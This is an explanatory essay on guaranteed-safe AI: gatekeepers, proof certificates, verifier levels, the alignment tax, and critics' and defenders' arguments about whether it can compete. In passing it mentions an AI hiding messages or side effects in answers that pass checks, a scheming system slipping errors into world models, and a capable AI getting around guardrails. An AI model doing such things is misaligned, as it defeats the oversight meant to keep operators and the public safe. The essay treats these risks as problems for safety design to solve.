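# Can guaranteed-safe AI compete? Its costs, and the coordination it would need

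## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what it could cost

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which people would use an AI system's outputs only when those outputs have a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee can be a mathematical proof that the system will never do some forbidden thing or, where nobody can find such a proof, an upper limit on the probability that it will. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

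AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. They ask a model many questions and count the unsafe answers, or they have skilled people try to provoke it into misbehaving (red-teaming). These tests can reveal faults, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is safe on inputs nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues want the kind of assurance that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear power stations, where the developer has to state its assumptions and show that the risk stays under a set limit. Guaranteed-safe AI would compete with unrestricted AI, meaning systems that firms deploy without such a guarantee, however much they test and monitor them.

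### The three parts, worked through on a power grid

A guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether, given the world model, the system or one of its outputs meets the specification.

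Power dispatch shows how they fit together. Dispatch means deciding, minute by minute, how much each power station should generate and when batteries should charge, so that supply keeps up with demand. Dalrymple (2024) listed it as a candidate application in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Suppose an AI system does this job and may act only if a checked bound on the risk of a blackout holds. All figures in this example are invented.

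The world model would contain the physics of the lines, the failure rates of the equipment, and forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand. It can leave out anything that has no bearing on blackouts. It has to represent ignorance as well as chance. Engineers may know from their records how likely a transformer is to fail, but they may have no sound probability for how a million households will behave in an unprecedented heatwave. For cases like that, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them.

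The specification might require that the probability of a dispatch schedule causing a blackout in the next hour stay below one in a million. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and Dalrymple and colleagues think such criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. Somebody also has to define "causing". Dalrymple's example compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the schedule.

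Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from 0 to 10. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly strong kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that use the system's internal states to search for inputs that break it. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, which is of limited use in practice. At level 8, it can also report how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability is no higher than the stated one; a full proof is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong, though their definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows somewhat weaker guarantees.

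Dalrymple calls the safeguard that puts this into practice a gatekeeper. In a grid control room, it would work roughly like this. The dispatch AI proposes a schedule. An AI system, possibly the same one with different training, searches for an argument that the schedule keeps the blackout risk under the limit. It writes the argument up as a proof certificate, a record that others can check without trusting its source. A small, separate program checks the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the schedule goes out to the power stations. If the certificate is invalid or doesn't arrive in time, a backup controller takes over. The backup runs the grid less well, but its guarantees hold in a wider range of conditions. Meanwhile, a monitor compares incoming readings with the world model to detect whether the model has stopped matching the grid.

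The arrangement relies on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find and still easy to check, with a checker of a few hundred lines of code. Dalrymple is therefore willing to leave the search to powerful AI that nobody fully trusts. But Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, wrote in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She puts more hope in learned certificates. The classic model for these is the Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls as a system runs, which shows that the system settles down. Engineers can seldom write one by hand for a system this complicated, but they may be able to train a neural network to serve as one and then check it.

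In symbols, Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩:

- π, the policy, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- m, the world model, takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with more than one member expresses ignorance about the right probabilities.
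- ψ, the specification, gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. On the grid, that number could be the worst-case probability of a blackout.
- V, the verifier, computes or estimates that number and returns a range for it.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies inside a permissible set. For example, if the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.000001 and the verifier returns the range from 0 to 0.0000004, the dispatch AI is allowed to act.

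All of this holds relative to the world model, m. If m is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property that the verifier has proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and each step lasts five minutes, this lower bound falls to about 97% over a day. Approving only short stretches at a time keeps the bound higher and leaves the verifier less to check.

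### The alignment tax and its four components

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a safe system gives up in capability, speed or money compared with the best unsafe alternative. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry dates the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system if there is no tax, while the maximum tax means that making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

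The tax on guaranteed-safe AI has four components: tasks the system cannot do because no specification exists, lower performance on the tasks it can do, delay, and money. The last three are familiar from other AI safety work. Kokotajlo (2020) separated them in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made nearly the same division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

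On the grid, lower performance would mean schedules that burn more fuel than they need to, because the AI has to pass over cheaper ones whose safety the verifier cannot establish. Leike suggests measuring such losses in computation. If the safe system needs T% more computing per use to get back to the unsafe system's performance, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. A model that produces four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, pays 30%. (Leike wrote 40%, and a reader corrected the sum.)

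Building the world model may delay deployment by months or years, and from then on the verifier must check every decision, which adds further delay. How much a late start matters depends on how the race unfolds. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which an AI system suddenly starts to improve very fast and gives its owner control of the future. In that race, a project that arrives 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy over several decades, he thinks dates hardly matter and the outcome depends on cost and performance.

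The costs include paying people to build models and write specifications, and computing for proof search. General-purpose AI may take over some of this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for that team into tools for modelling and proof.

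Tasks without a specification are a different kind of loss, which Leike's conversion into computation can't capture because no amount of computing closes the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, a specification that is hard to write. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Until somebody settles these matters, the verifier has no specification to check answers against, and the gatekeeper has no grounds for releasing any of them, however many the chatbot produces.

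Measuring something easier than harm, such as the number of user complaints, is risky. The measure may track harm well enough in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system starts optimising for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. More computation could make this mismatch worse.

The gap can still shrink. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also note that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can formalise what it means for a car to drive safely even if they can't formalise what it means to recognise a pedestrian. Using computing power for this research might well be worthwhile, but it would produce a new specification, and the task would stay off limits until people accepted that specification as a fair statement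 of what they want.

### Costs that recur and costs that do not

The size of the tax also depends on how much work developers must repeat for each new system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI compares well with testing in this respect. Developers have to repeat a thorough programme of tests for every system, but once they had a good specification and a scalable method of verification, they would be able to reuse both at a much lower marginal cost. Different grid operators could likewise use the same definition of a blackout and the same trusted proof checker.

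Other costs on the grid recur. Each schedule needs its own certificate, each over-cautious schedule wastes fuel, and the world model needs updating as households install solar panels. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) makes the same distinction between "once-and-done" problems, like making buildings out of fire-resistant materials, and "ongoing" ones like computer security, where each advance in the technology opens new routes of attack. He thinks mixtures of the two are common, and he models the safety tax as varying with the technology's capability, typically rising to a peak before leveling off. A developer who could afford the long-run tax might therefore still be unwilling to pay it at its peak.

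A very high cost per use may be bearable if few uses incur it. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), Ozzie Gooen calculates that making 0.1% of an AI system's actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. He has costly, carefully vetted AI agents in mind more than proofs, but the same arithmetic applies to proofs. It requires that dangerous actions be rare and that somebody can identify them in advance. That seems plausible for an office assistant, but most of what a system that dispatches power does all day is dangerous.

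### How much value would be enough

Dalrymple expresses the tax as one number, the competitiveness fraction, and uses it in a simple game-theoretic model of two rivals. The fraction is the share of unrestricted AI's economic value that guaranteed-safe AI can deliver in the same period. A fraction of one means there is no tax, and a fraction near zero means the tax takes almost all of that value. How large must the fraction be for people to choose the safe system freely?

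The fraction alone does not settle that, because it is an average. If it is 20%, guaranteed-safe systems might do a fifth of all jobs as well as unrestricted AI and none of the others, and buyers could use them for that fifth. Or they might do every job at a fifth of the value, and hardly anyone would buy them. In a single industry, the safe system could be worth more than its rival if operators would never let an unproven AI control their equipment. It also matters who bears the damage. A company that buys a dispatch AI pays only part of the cost of a blackout, so the public might accept a lower fraction than the company would.

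According to LessWrong, Christiano sees two ways to deal with an alignment tax, which are to reduce it until developers are willing to accept it or to find the will to accept it as it stands. People who have thought about guaranteed-safe AI take four further positions. First, sceptics whom Dalrymple describes but does not name think it would lose an open competition, because it would take too long and deliver too little while the economy adopted mainstream AI. Second, Dalrymple and Ammann think trustworthiness would be worth its cost in work where errors are expensive, since guarantees would let organisations use AI where they now hold back. Third, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, think developers should have to prove safety above some threshold of risk or capability, whether or not buyers ask for proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's own 2023 paper presents provably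 safe systems as the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. Fourth, Dalrymple thinks rivals could agree to require guarantees of one another if the safe route took under 15 years and yielded more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value along the way. However, Ammann judged in 2026 that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

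## The view that verified-only AI would lose an open competition

Sceptics of guaranteed-safe AI seldom spell out their economic argument. Most of them ask whether the guarantees are possible at all, and what they think about competition comes out along the way. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Each kind of output needs its own world model and its own safety specification.
2. Much of what people pay AI for, such as advice, prose, research and open-ended work by AI agents, has neither.
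3. Where a model and a specification are possible, building and checking them takes time and expert labour.
4. Meanwhile, rivals without the rule take the market and reinvest what they earn in better AI.

If all four hold, anyone who uses only verified outputs falls further behind each year. But some of this may be true only of current tools. One way to find out is to imagine an AI system that instantly finds any proof that exists, using no resources. This idea is less fanciful than when the critics wrote, because AI has since become much better at mathematics.

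Most of the material in this section comes from two critics. Andrew Dickson published the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in 2024. (Formal verification means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a program or design meets its specification.) Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs and attended the workshop where the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues was drafted. Nora Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Steve Omohundro added his own reply below hers.

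### Each kind of output needs its own model and specification

The sharpest disagreement is over DNA synthesisers, the machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a given sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what all the genetic material in a human body does, and he thinks the calculation would have to go down to the level of quantum chemistry. Dickson reached a similar conclusion, arguing that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole body for years. The most advanced simulation he could find, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

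Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make only those. Ammann suggested a more flexible check, which would pair every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone, so nobody needs to simulate a body. She conceded that even this is too hard for now.

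Both replies make the scientific problem smaller by giving up useful output. A list of permitted sequences excludes any sequence the board hasn't considered, including ones a research laboratory may want to order. Ammann's check would reject some helpful gene therapies, as she says. It also covers only infection, whereas Dickson had pointed out that someone might use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

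Neither scheme helps with a new kind of task, such as dispatching power, because reusing a world model and a specification saves work only when a new AI model is built for the same task. To cover more kinds of task, Ammann relies on a good workflow that could produce a great many applications, though each may be narrow.

Whether verified-only AI can compete depends on how much each task is worth. Suppose a model and specification for one kind of task cost £2 million (an invented figure). Using AI for a task worth £1 million a year would recover that in two years, but for a task worth £10,000 a year it would take 200. ARIA's programme looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, where £2 million hardly matters. A general-purpose chatbot can also do the small tasks, and its developer spends far less than £2 million on each. Making proofs free would not change this much,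 because the £2 million is spent on the model and the specification.

### Much of what people pay for has neither

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI concede that it may not suit many tasks. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety looks intractable. She also thinks it is poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out across a large group. She considers it a good fit for management and control problems in power grids, supply chains, and research and development.

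Dickson's example of misinformation shows why language is difficult. Someone who receives a chatbot's answer might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the person building the world model can't tell in advance whose mind to include. It is also unclear what the specification would forbid, because a genuine photograph can badly mislead people out of context.

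One of Ammann's own safeguards adds a further restriction. An AI system could hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes every check, so she would require a second proof, showing that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which limits it to controlling one bit of information, whereas a choice among 1,024 acceptable schedules could carry ten bits. Some scheduling problems have a single best answer, at least with a rule for breaking ties, but letters, business plans and advice do not. Ammann would allow a looser version that caps the information in the choice, but a page of prose would need a very high cap.

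One commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify if such AI were limited to tasks with provably sound and unique answers. Ammann gives no figure in the post, saying only that there are more suitable domains "than you might think at first sight". Hatfield-Dodds, in the same comments, complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. That complaint also seems fair when applied to the case for competitiveness, because the domains where guarantees look achievable are a small part of what customers now buy from a general model.

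Omohundro goes much further than Ammann. He holds that a powerful AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem humans want solved just as well as an unrestricted AI. If he is right, there is no coverage problem. But his claim assumes that somebody can write the formal statement, which is what we lack for advice or prose. Hatfield-Dodds had a related worry about proposals to have AI write verified software in place of general AI. He is happy to use such software where it works better, but he expects machine learning to keep its lead at what it does best, so proofs would not cover those tasks.

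Software is the most promising area, because programmers can often say exactly what a program should do. When ARIA changed course in 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. But even some software properties are hard to prove. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a programmer who favours proof-carrying code (software delivered with a machine-checkable proof) pointed out that one can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that it will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. That proof would require a description of every system the program might touch. The same difficulty applies to an AI agent that books travel, buys supplies or does research online, because it constantly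 uses other people's systems.

Of the four premises, this one would survive free proof most clearly, since even a perfect prover needs a statement to prove.

### Building and checking takes time and experts

Hardly anyone works this way yet on the most capable models. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. They judged that methods for proving quantitative safety properties are neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems, and that nobody can yet use them to give strong assurances about how such systems behave. The report, whose steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, still recommends more research on these methods.

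The judgement applies most directly to guarantees about the AI models themselves, and a gatekeeper needs less than that. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the billions of numbers inside a large model are too hard to reason about, and she wants proofs about the effects of the model's outputs instead. But the systems engineers have produced proofs for are simpler than the ones she has in mind, and she admits that those proofs took a great deal of work.

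The stronger the guarantee, the more labour it takes. Dickson read the advocates as promising failure rates of zero, which would make the work close to endless. Martinez Suñe corrected him, saying that the limit on the chance of harm need not be zero. Dickson also questioned how much the labour would achieve. Missions to Mars have historically failed about half the time, and he cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate from 50% to about 60%, an improvement a customer would pay for, but perhaps not at any price.

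He thinks most of the work comes before anyone starts on a proof. Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and people still had to proofread the resulting 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a world model has to be true but need not be exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without predicting the temperature. She mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball, but modelling it as three springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She notes, however, that nobody had certified how far the springs might be off. The example shows that a simple model can be good enough for playing well, which is a lower standard than a guarantee.

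A safety bound can be true but uninformative. For example, a grid operator learns nothing from being told that the risk of a blackout is below 100%. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that bounds both true and informative are feasible in the settings that matter, and he described the programme as "vaporware", though he said he would love to see a demonstration project prove him wrong. Dickson argued that proofs that drones cannot crash would be worth a fortune, so somebody would have produced some by now if they were remotely practical. His argument is decent evidence about the past, but it applies to the future only if the price of expert labour stays the same, and AI is changing that price.

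Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs but thought that major help with modelling would have to wait for superintelligence, by which time it would be too late. He argued that a machine as good as a human expert would only add to the millions of hours that experts have already spent. This part of his case has held up worst, at least for engineered systems. Dalrymple said in 2025 that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the new version of *Safeguarded AI* that AI agents produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. Neither observation shows that AI can model a virus inside a body, but modelling a factory or a firewall is much more like programming than biology.

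Ammann complained in 2026 that checking has not kept up with this flood of software. Proofs that took no effort to produce would help enormously, but trust would then depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the time people need to read those carefully would become the next bottleneck. She does not want AI to write world models unsupervised, because a mistaken or scheming system could introduce errors. Her programme is funding tools that would let a small team audit the work of many AI agents. If the tools work, much of the premise about labour no longer holds. Otherwise, human reading speed will limit verified AI but not its rivals.

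Even if proofs took no work to produce, someone would also have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. Dickson thinks this would take intensive, continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann would tie each proof to its system with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. This would require fewer inspectors, but someone would have to build the hardware and have reason to trust it.

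### Rivals take the market and reinvest

Leike wrote in 2022 that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Businesses that rent a language model over the internet can switch suppliers easily, and being 10% more expensive could lose a company many customers in the long run. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He noted that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

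His figures also show why a tax on every action would be hard to sustain in competition. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a larger model would be a smaller share of the total. A tax on every action does not shrink in this way. The total grows with every sale, and a competitor without the tax can undercut the safe product for as long as both are on the market. Even if finding certificates cost nothing, the AI would still lose value by passing over good actions that it cannot certify.

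Leike makes one large exception, for AI that does alignment research. Such AI does not compete for customers, so it might still be practical with a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original cost. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Guaranteed-safe AI might similarly be practical in public laboratories, though this would not make it competitive in the market.

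Restrictions do not always reduce sales. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a plain GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, because the plain model had not been trained to help them. But that training improved the answers, whereas a gatekeeper only withholds some of them.

A contributor to LessWrong argued in early 2023 that small safety taxes are fatal only in an efficient market, and that AI would probably become an oligopoly of a few large, cautious companies under little competitive pressure. Competition has been stronger than that. According to the Singapore Consensus, revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, investment in AI was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, and models that anyone can download were 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. The premise about reinvestment therefore looks sound. Because that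 premise concerns incentives, cheaper proofs weaken it only to the extent that they narrow the gap between verified and unverified products.

Customers can also get around the limits a supplier puts on its AI. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can turn a purely advisory tool into an agent by asking it, in a loop, for the best next action written as commands for a robot. Omohundro would address this by placing gatekeepers around the machinery that AI might act on, whoever built the AI. Safety would then depend on the owners of the machinery, who also face competition.

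The bluntest version of the economic objection came from a LessWrong commenter, who called Dalrymple's 5% threshold for an agreement between rivals a "95% safety tax". The commenter doubted that anyone would adopt it voluntarily and concluded that it would probably need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints. Another reader replied that, as they understood it, the 5% applies only until the period of acute danger ends. Dalrymple also paired the plan with a governance proposal and never meant it to rely on the market alone.

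Even if the sacrifice is temporary, as in the reply about timing, somebody still has to persuade rivals to make it. If the 5% consists of grids and supply chains where guaranteed-safe AI does the whole job well, operators there may adopt it without enforcement. But unrestricted AI would go on earning and reinvesting the other 95%, and preventing that would take a rule that binds people who don't need proofs. ARIA's programme no longer relies on such a rule. It now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, where verified software can help even if unrestricted AI keeps most of the market.

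## The view that trustworthiness would repay the cost

People who expect guaranteed-safe AI to repay its cost make three separate arguments. Developers could spread the cost of specifications and verifiers over many systems. Guarantees could allow them to sell AI in markets where distrust now prevents its use. And a firm could pay for guarantees only on the few tasks that are dangerous.

### Spreading the cost over many systems

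Developers are tempted to skip a safety measure if it is expensive, and if the expense recurs, they are tempted again with every new model. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues stress reusing specifications and verification methods.

Suppose the world model, specification and verifier cost F to build, using them to check each new system costs v, and a full test campaign for each system costs t. For n systems, verification costs F + nv and testing costs nt, so verification is cheaper once n exceeds F/(t − v). With invented figures of £20 million for F, £1 million for v and £3 million for t, the two cost the same after ten systems. If v is as large as t, verification always costs more.

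Whether v stays low as models change depends on what the proof is about. If it is about the neural network itself, someone has to prove the property again after retraining, because the network has changed. Dalrymple's gatekeeper can avoid this by checking each decision instead, so the developer can replace the AI without redoing the groundwork.

Changes in the environment are harder to deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. For example, people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. That would undermine an earlier safety test, but it would equally undermine a world model that assumed the earlier behaviour. One of their remedies is to approve a system for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes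 a new verification. This protects the public, but the developer has to keep paying for new verifications.

The contrast with testing is also weaker than it looks, since a developer can cheaply rerun an old set of questions on a new model. But old questions become less reliable as tests. In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that most of the downloadable models his team had tried lost benchmark points after a little further training on anything. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A specification should last longer, because a valid proof has to cover every case in the world model, not just a list of known questions.

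Another problem is who pays F. As the law professor Yonathan Arbel explains in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), a firm that shares a safety breakthrough bears the cost of developing it, while its competitors use it for free. The more reusable a specification is, the more those competitors gain. Public money can pay for the initial development, as ARIA's does, but someone must still pay for upkeep. The case for amortisation therefore looks strongest for things like proof checkers and models of power-line physics, which change slowly and serve many users, and much weaker where the world model has to be updated as people's behaviour changes.

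### Opening markets that distrust keeps closed

When ARIA launched its programme, Dalrymple named two economic claims that it would try to refute. The first was that training an AI system to provably satisfy a safety specification "wouldn't be economically competitive". ARIA hoped to answer this with a learned controller for a complex system, tested in simulation, that had verified limits on its risk and still beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience. The second was that nobody would use certified systems, because the economy would adopt only mainstream AI. To answer this, ARIA wanted an organisation to keep a certified system running in production. When the programme changed course in 2025, ARIA ended its search for the team that was to have worked on the controller.

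Dalrymple expected adoption because unreliability keeps AI out of many valuable uses. The uses he had in mind included power dispatch, medical devices, clinical trials and air traffic control. He thought a gatekeeper could bring frontier AI into businesses where reliability matters, beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales.

Where customers refuse to use unrestricted AI, a certified system only has to beat whatever they use now. Suppose the certified system would save a grid operator 3% of its fuel, and unrestricted AI would save 10%. An operator that refuses to use unrestricted AI on its equipment will still buy the certified system. This is the best reply to the sceptics' point about competition, but it works only as long as the operator keeps refusing.

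There is decent evidence that people and insurers distrust AI. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, cites polling in which 32% of Americans said they trust AI, and expects low trust to slow the uptake of valuable uses. It says unreliability is becoming more dangerous in areas such as medical diagnosis and financial decisions. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. He also cites a March 2026 RAND report that found investment in AI trust and security could effectively pay for itself by encouraging adoption.

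None of this shows that customers want proofs. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who heads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that the trust gap is widening, and he compared AI with a bridge. People trust a bridge because an engineer stamped the drawings, inspectors check it, and a professional body can end an engineer's career over a bad calculation. AI companies could submit to the same kinds of oversight without proving their systems safe mathematically.

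Buyers might also settle for a good record, but whether that is enough depends on how rare failures must be. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without a failure. It takes about three million miles without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million miles, though a large fleet can cover that distance quickly.

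An AI running a power grid would take too long to build up a safety record. If the risk of a blackout has to stay below one in a million per hour, showing this with 95% confidence takes three million hours without a blackout, or about 340 years on a single grid. A new version of the AI would restart the count. Proof is therefore most useful where failures are rare and disastrous and there are few copies of the system to learn from. Even there, the operator could keep people in charge or rely on simulations instead. Where records build up quickly, as with cars, unrestricted AI can gain acceptance through its record, and the certified system then has to compete with it.

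Car makers have had mixed results from selling safety. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about the executive behind the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and went on to build one of the best-known brands in the industry. Arbel takes Volvo as the model for AI. But Volvo effectively gave its design away, and American law required seat belts in new cars from 1968, so it is hard to say how much buyers chose to pay for safety. The comparison is also imperfect because a gatekeeper blocks useful actions, whereas a seat belt doesn't limit what a car can do. Arbel also proposes a tax credit of, say, 10% for customers who choose certified AI, because the market may not fully price the properties he wants certified.

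### Paying only for the dangerous tasks

Gooen's point about rare, costly actions can be written as a formula. If an ordinary task costs 1 and a share f of tasks cost k times as much, the average cost is (1 − f) + fk = 1 + f(k − 1), which is f(k − 1) more than if every task were ordinary. If 1% of tasks cost 20 times as much, the average cost rises by 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

| Share of tasks treated | Added cost at 20 times the price | Added cost at 100 times the price |
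|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 19% | 99% |
| 10% | 190% | 990% |

Leike feared that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. If a safety guarantee makes a task 20 times as expensive, the total cost rises by less than 10% only when fewer than about one task in 190 has the guarantee.

The formula also works only if all tasks are the same size. Otherwise, it should use the dangerous tasks' share of spending instead of their share of the number of tasks. If the dangerous 1% already use ten times as much computing each as the others, making them 20 times as expensive raises the total bill by 174%.

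Somebody also has to know which tasks are dangerous. Gooen, in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, expects some to be obvious, such as developing frontier AI models or migrating a major company's database. He also suggests designing work so that critical steps happen in few places, as when a company gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account and everyone else has to file a request. This seems more reliable, because nobody has to guess what a request will lead to. For example, an AI system without credentials for a power grid's controls cannot switch off a line, whatever its instructions.

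Errors matter much more when tasks are sorted by their content. A service might handle ten million tasks a day, of which 1% are dangerous, with a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The filter would send 594,000 tasks a day for treatment, most of them harmless. If treated tasks had 20 times the usual price, the total bill would rise by 113%, compared with 19% if the filter made no errors. Another 1,000 dangerous tasks a day would go through with no guarantee, so the filter would limit the safety of the whole service however strong the proofs were.

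Some dangers arise only over many tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the plan for an AI system called Scientist AI, warns, as Hatfield-Dodds does, that repeated questions can turn an advisory system into an agent, even though each reply might look harmless. Small risks also add up. Ten thousand independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, carry a combined risk of about 1%.

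A grid operator can guard against actions that are harmless alone but harmful together by checking each action against the current state of the grid and capping the total risk. If switching off one line is harmless but switching off a second would cut off a town, the checker will stop the second. This depends on one party seeing every step. A user who divides a project among several AI services may leave none of them with enough information to detect the combined harm.

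The Scientist AI plan also requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since a more capable AI could find ways around it, so a cheap filter would not be enough. If screening a task costs a share s of what the task costs, the total cost rises by s + f(k − 1). With a guardrail as large as the model it checks, s might be close to 100%, and screening would then cost far more than the special treatment.

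### LawZero's case for Scientist AI

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Developers would train it to explain a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm and compares that with the risk of staying silent, and the system withholds the answer.

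Scientist AI offers looser assurance than a proof certificate. Bengio considers a mathematical definition of harm essentially impossible where people and society are involved, so the predictor works with harms described in ordinary language. This might let Scientist AI handle advice and prose, which formal specifications can't yet cover. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But the proof covers the training, not each answer, and it leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

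Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect training to cost significantly more than it does now, since only the objective and the treatment of the data change. He agreed that using Scientist AI as a guardrail would roughly double the computing cost, because a company would have to build two equally capable models. But a company that already monitors its AI with a second full-scale model pays about that much anyway, so switching to a more honest monitor could add little cost.

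He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computing power. It would have to reason in explicit steps, and he thinks a model that learns causes performs better when conditions change. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bengio and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where the claim of competitive performance depends on separate premises from the safety result.

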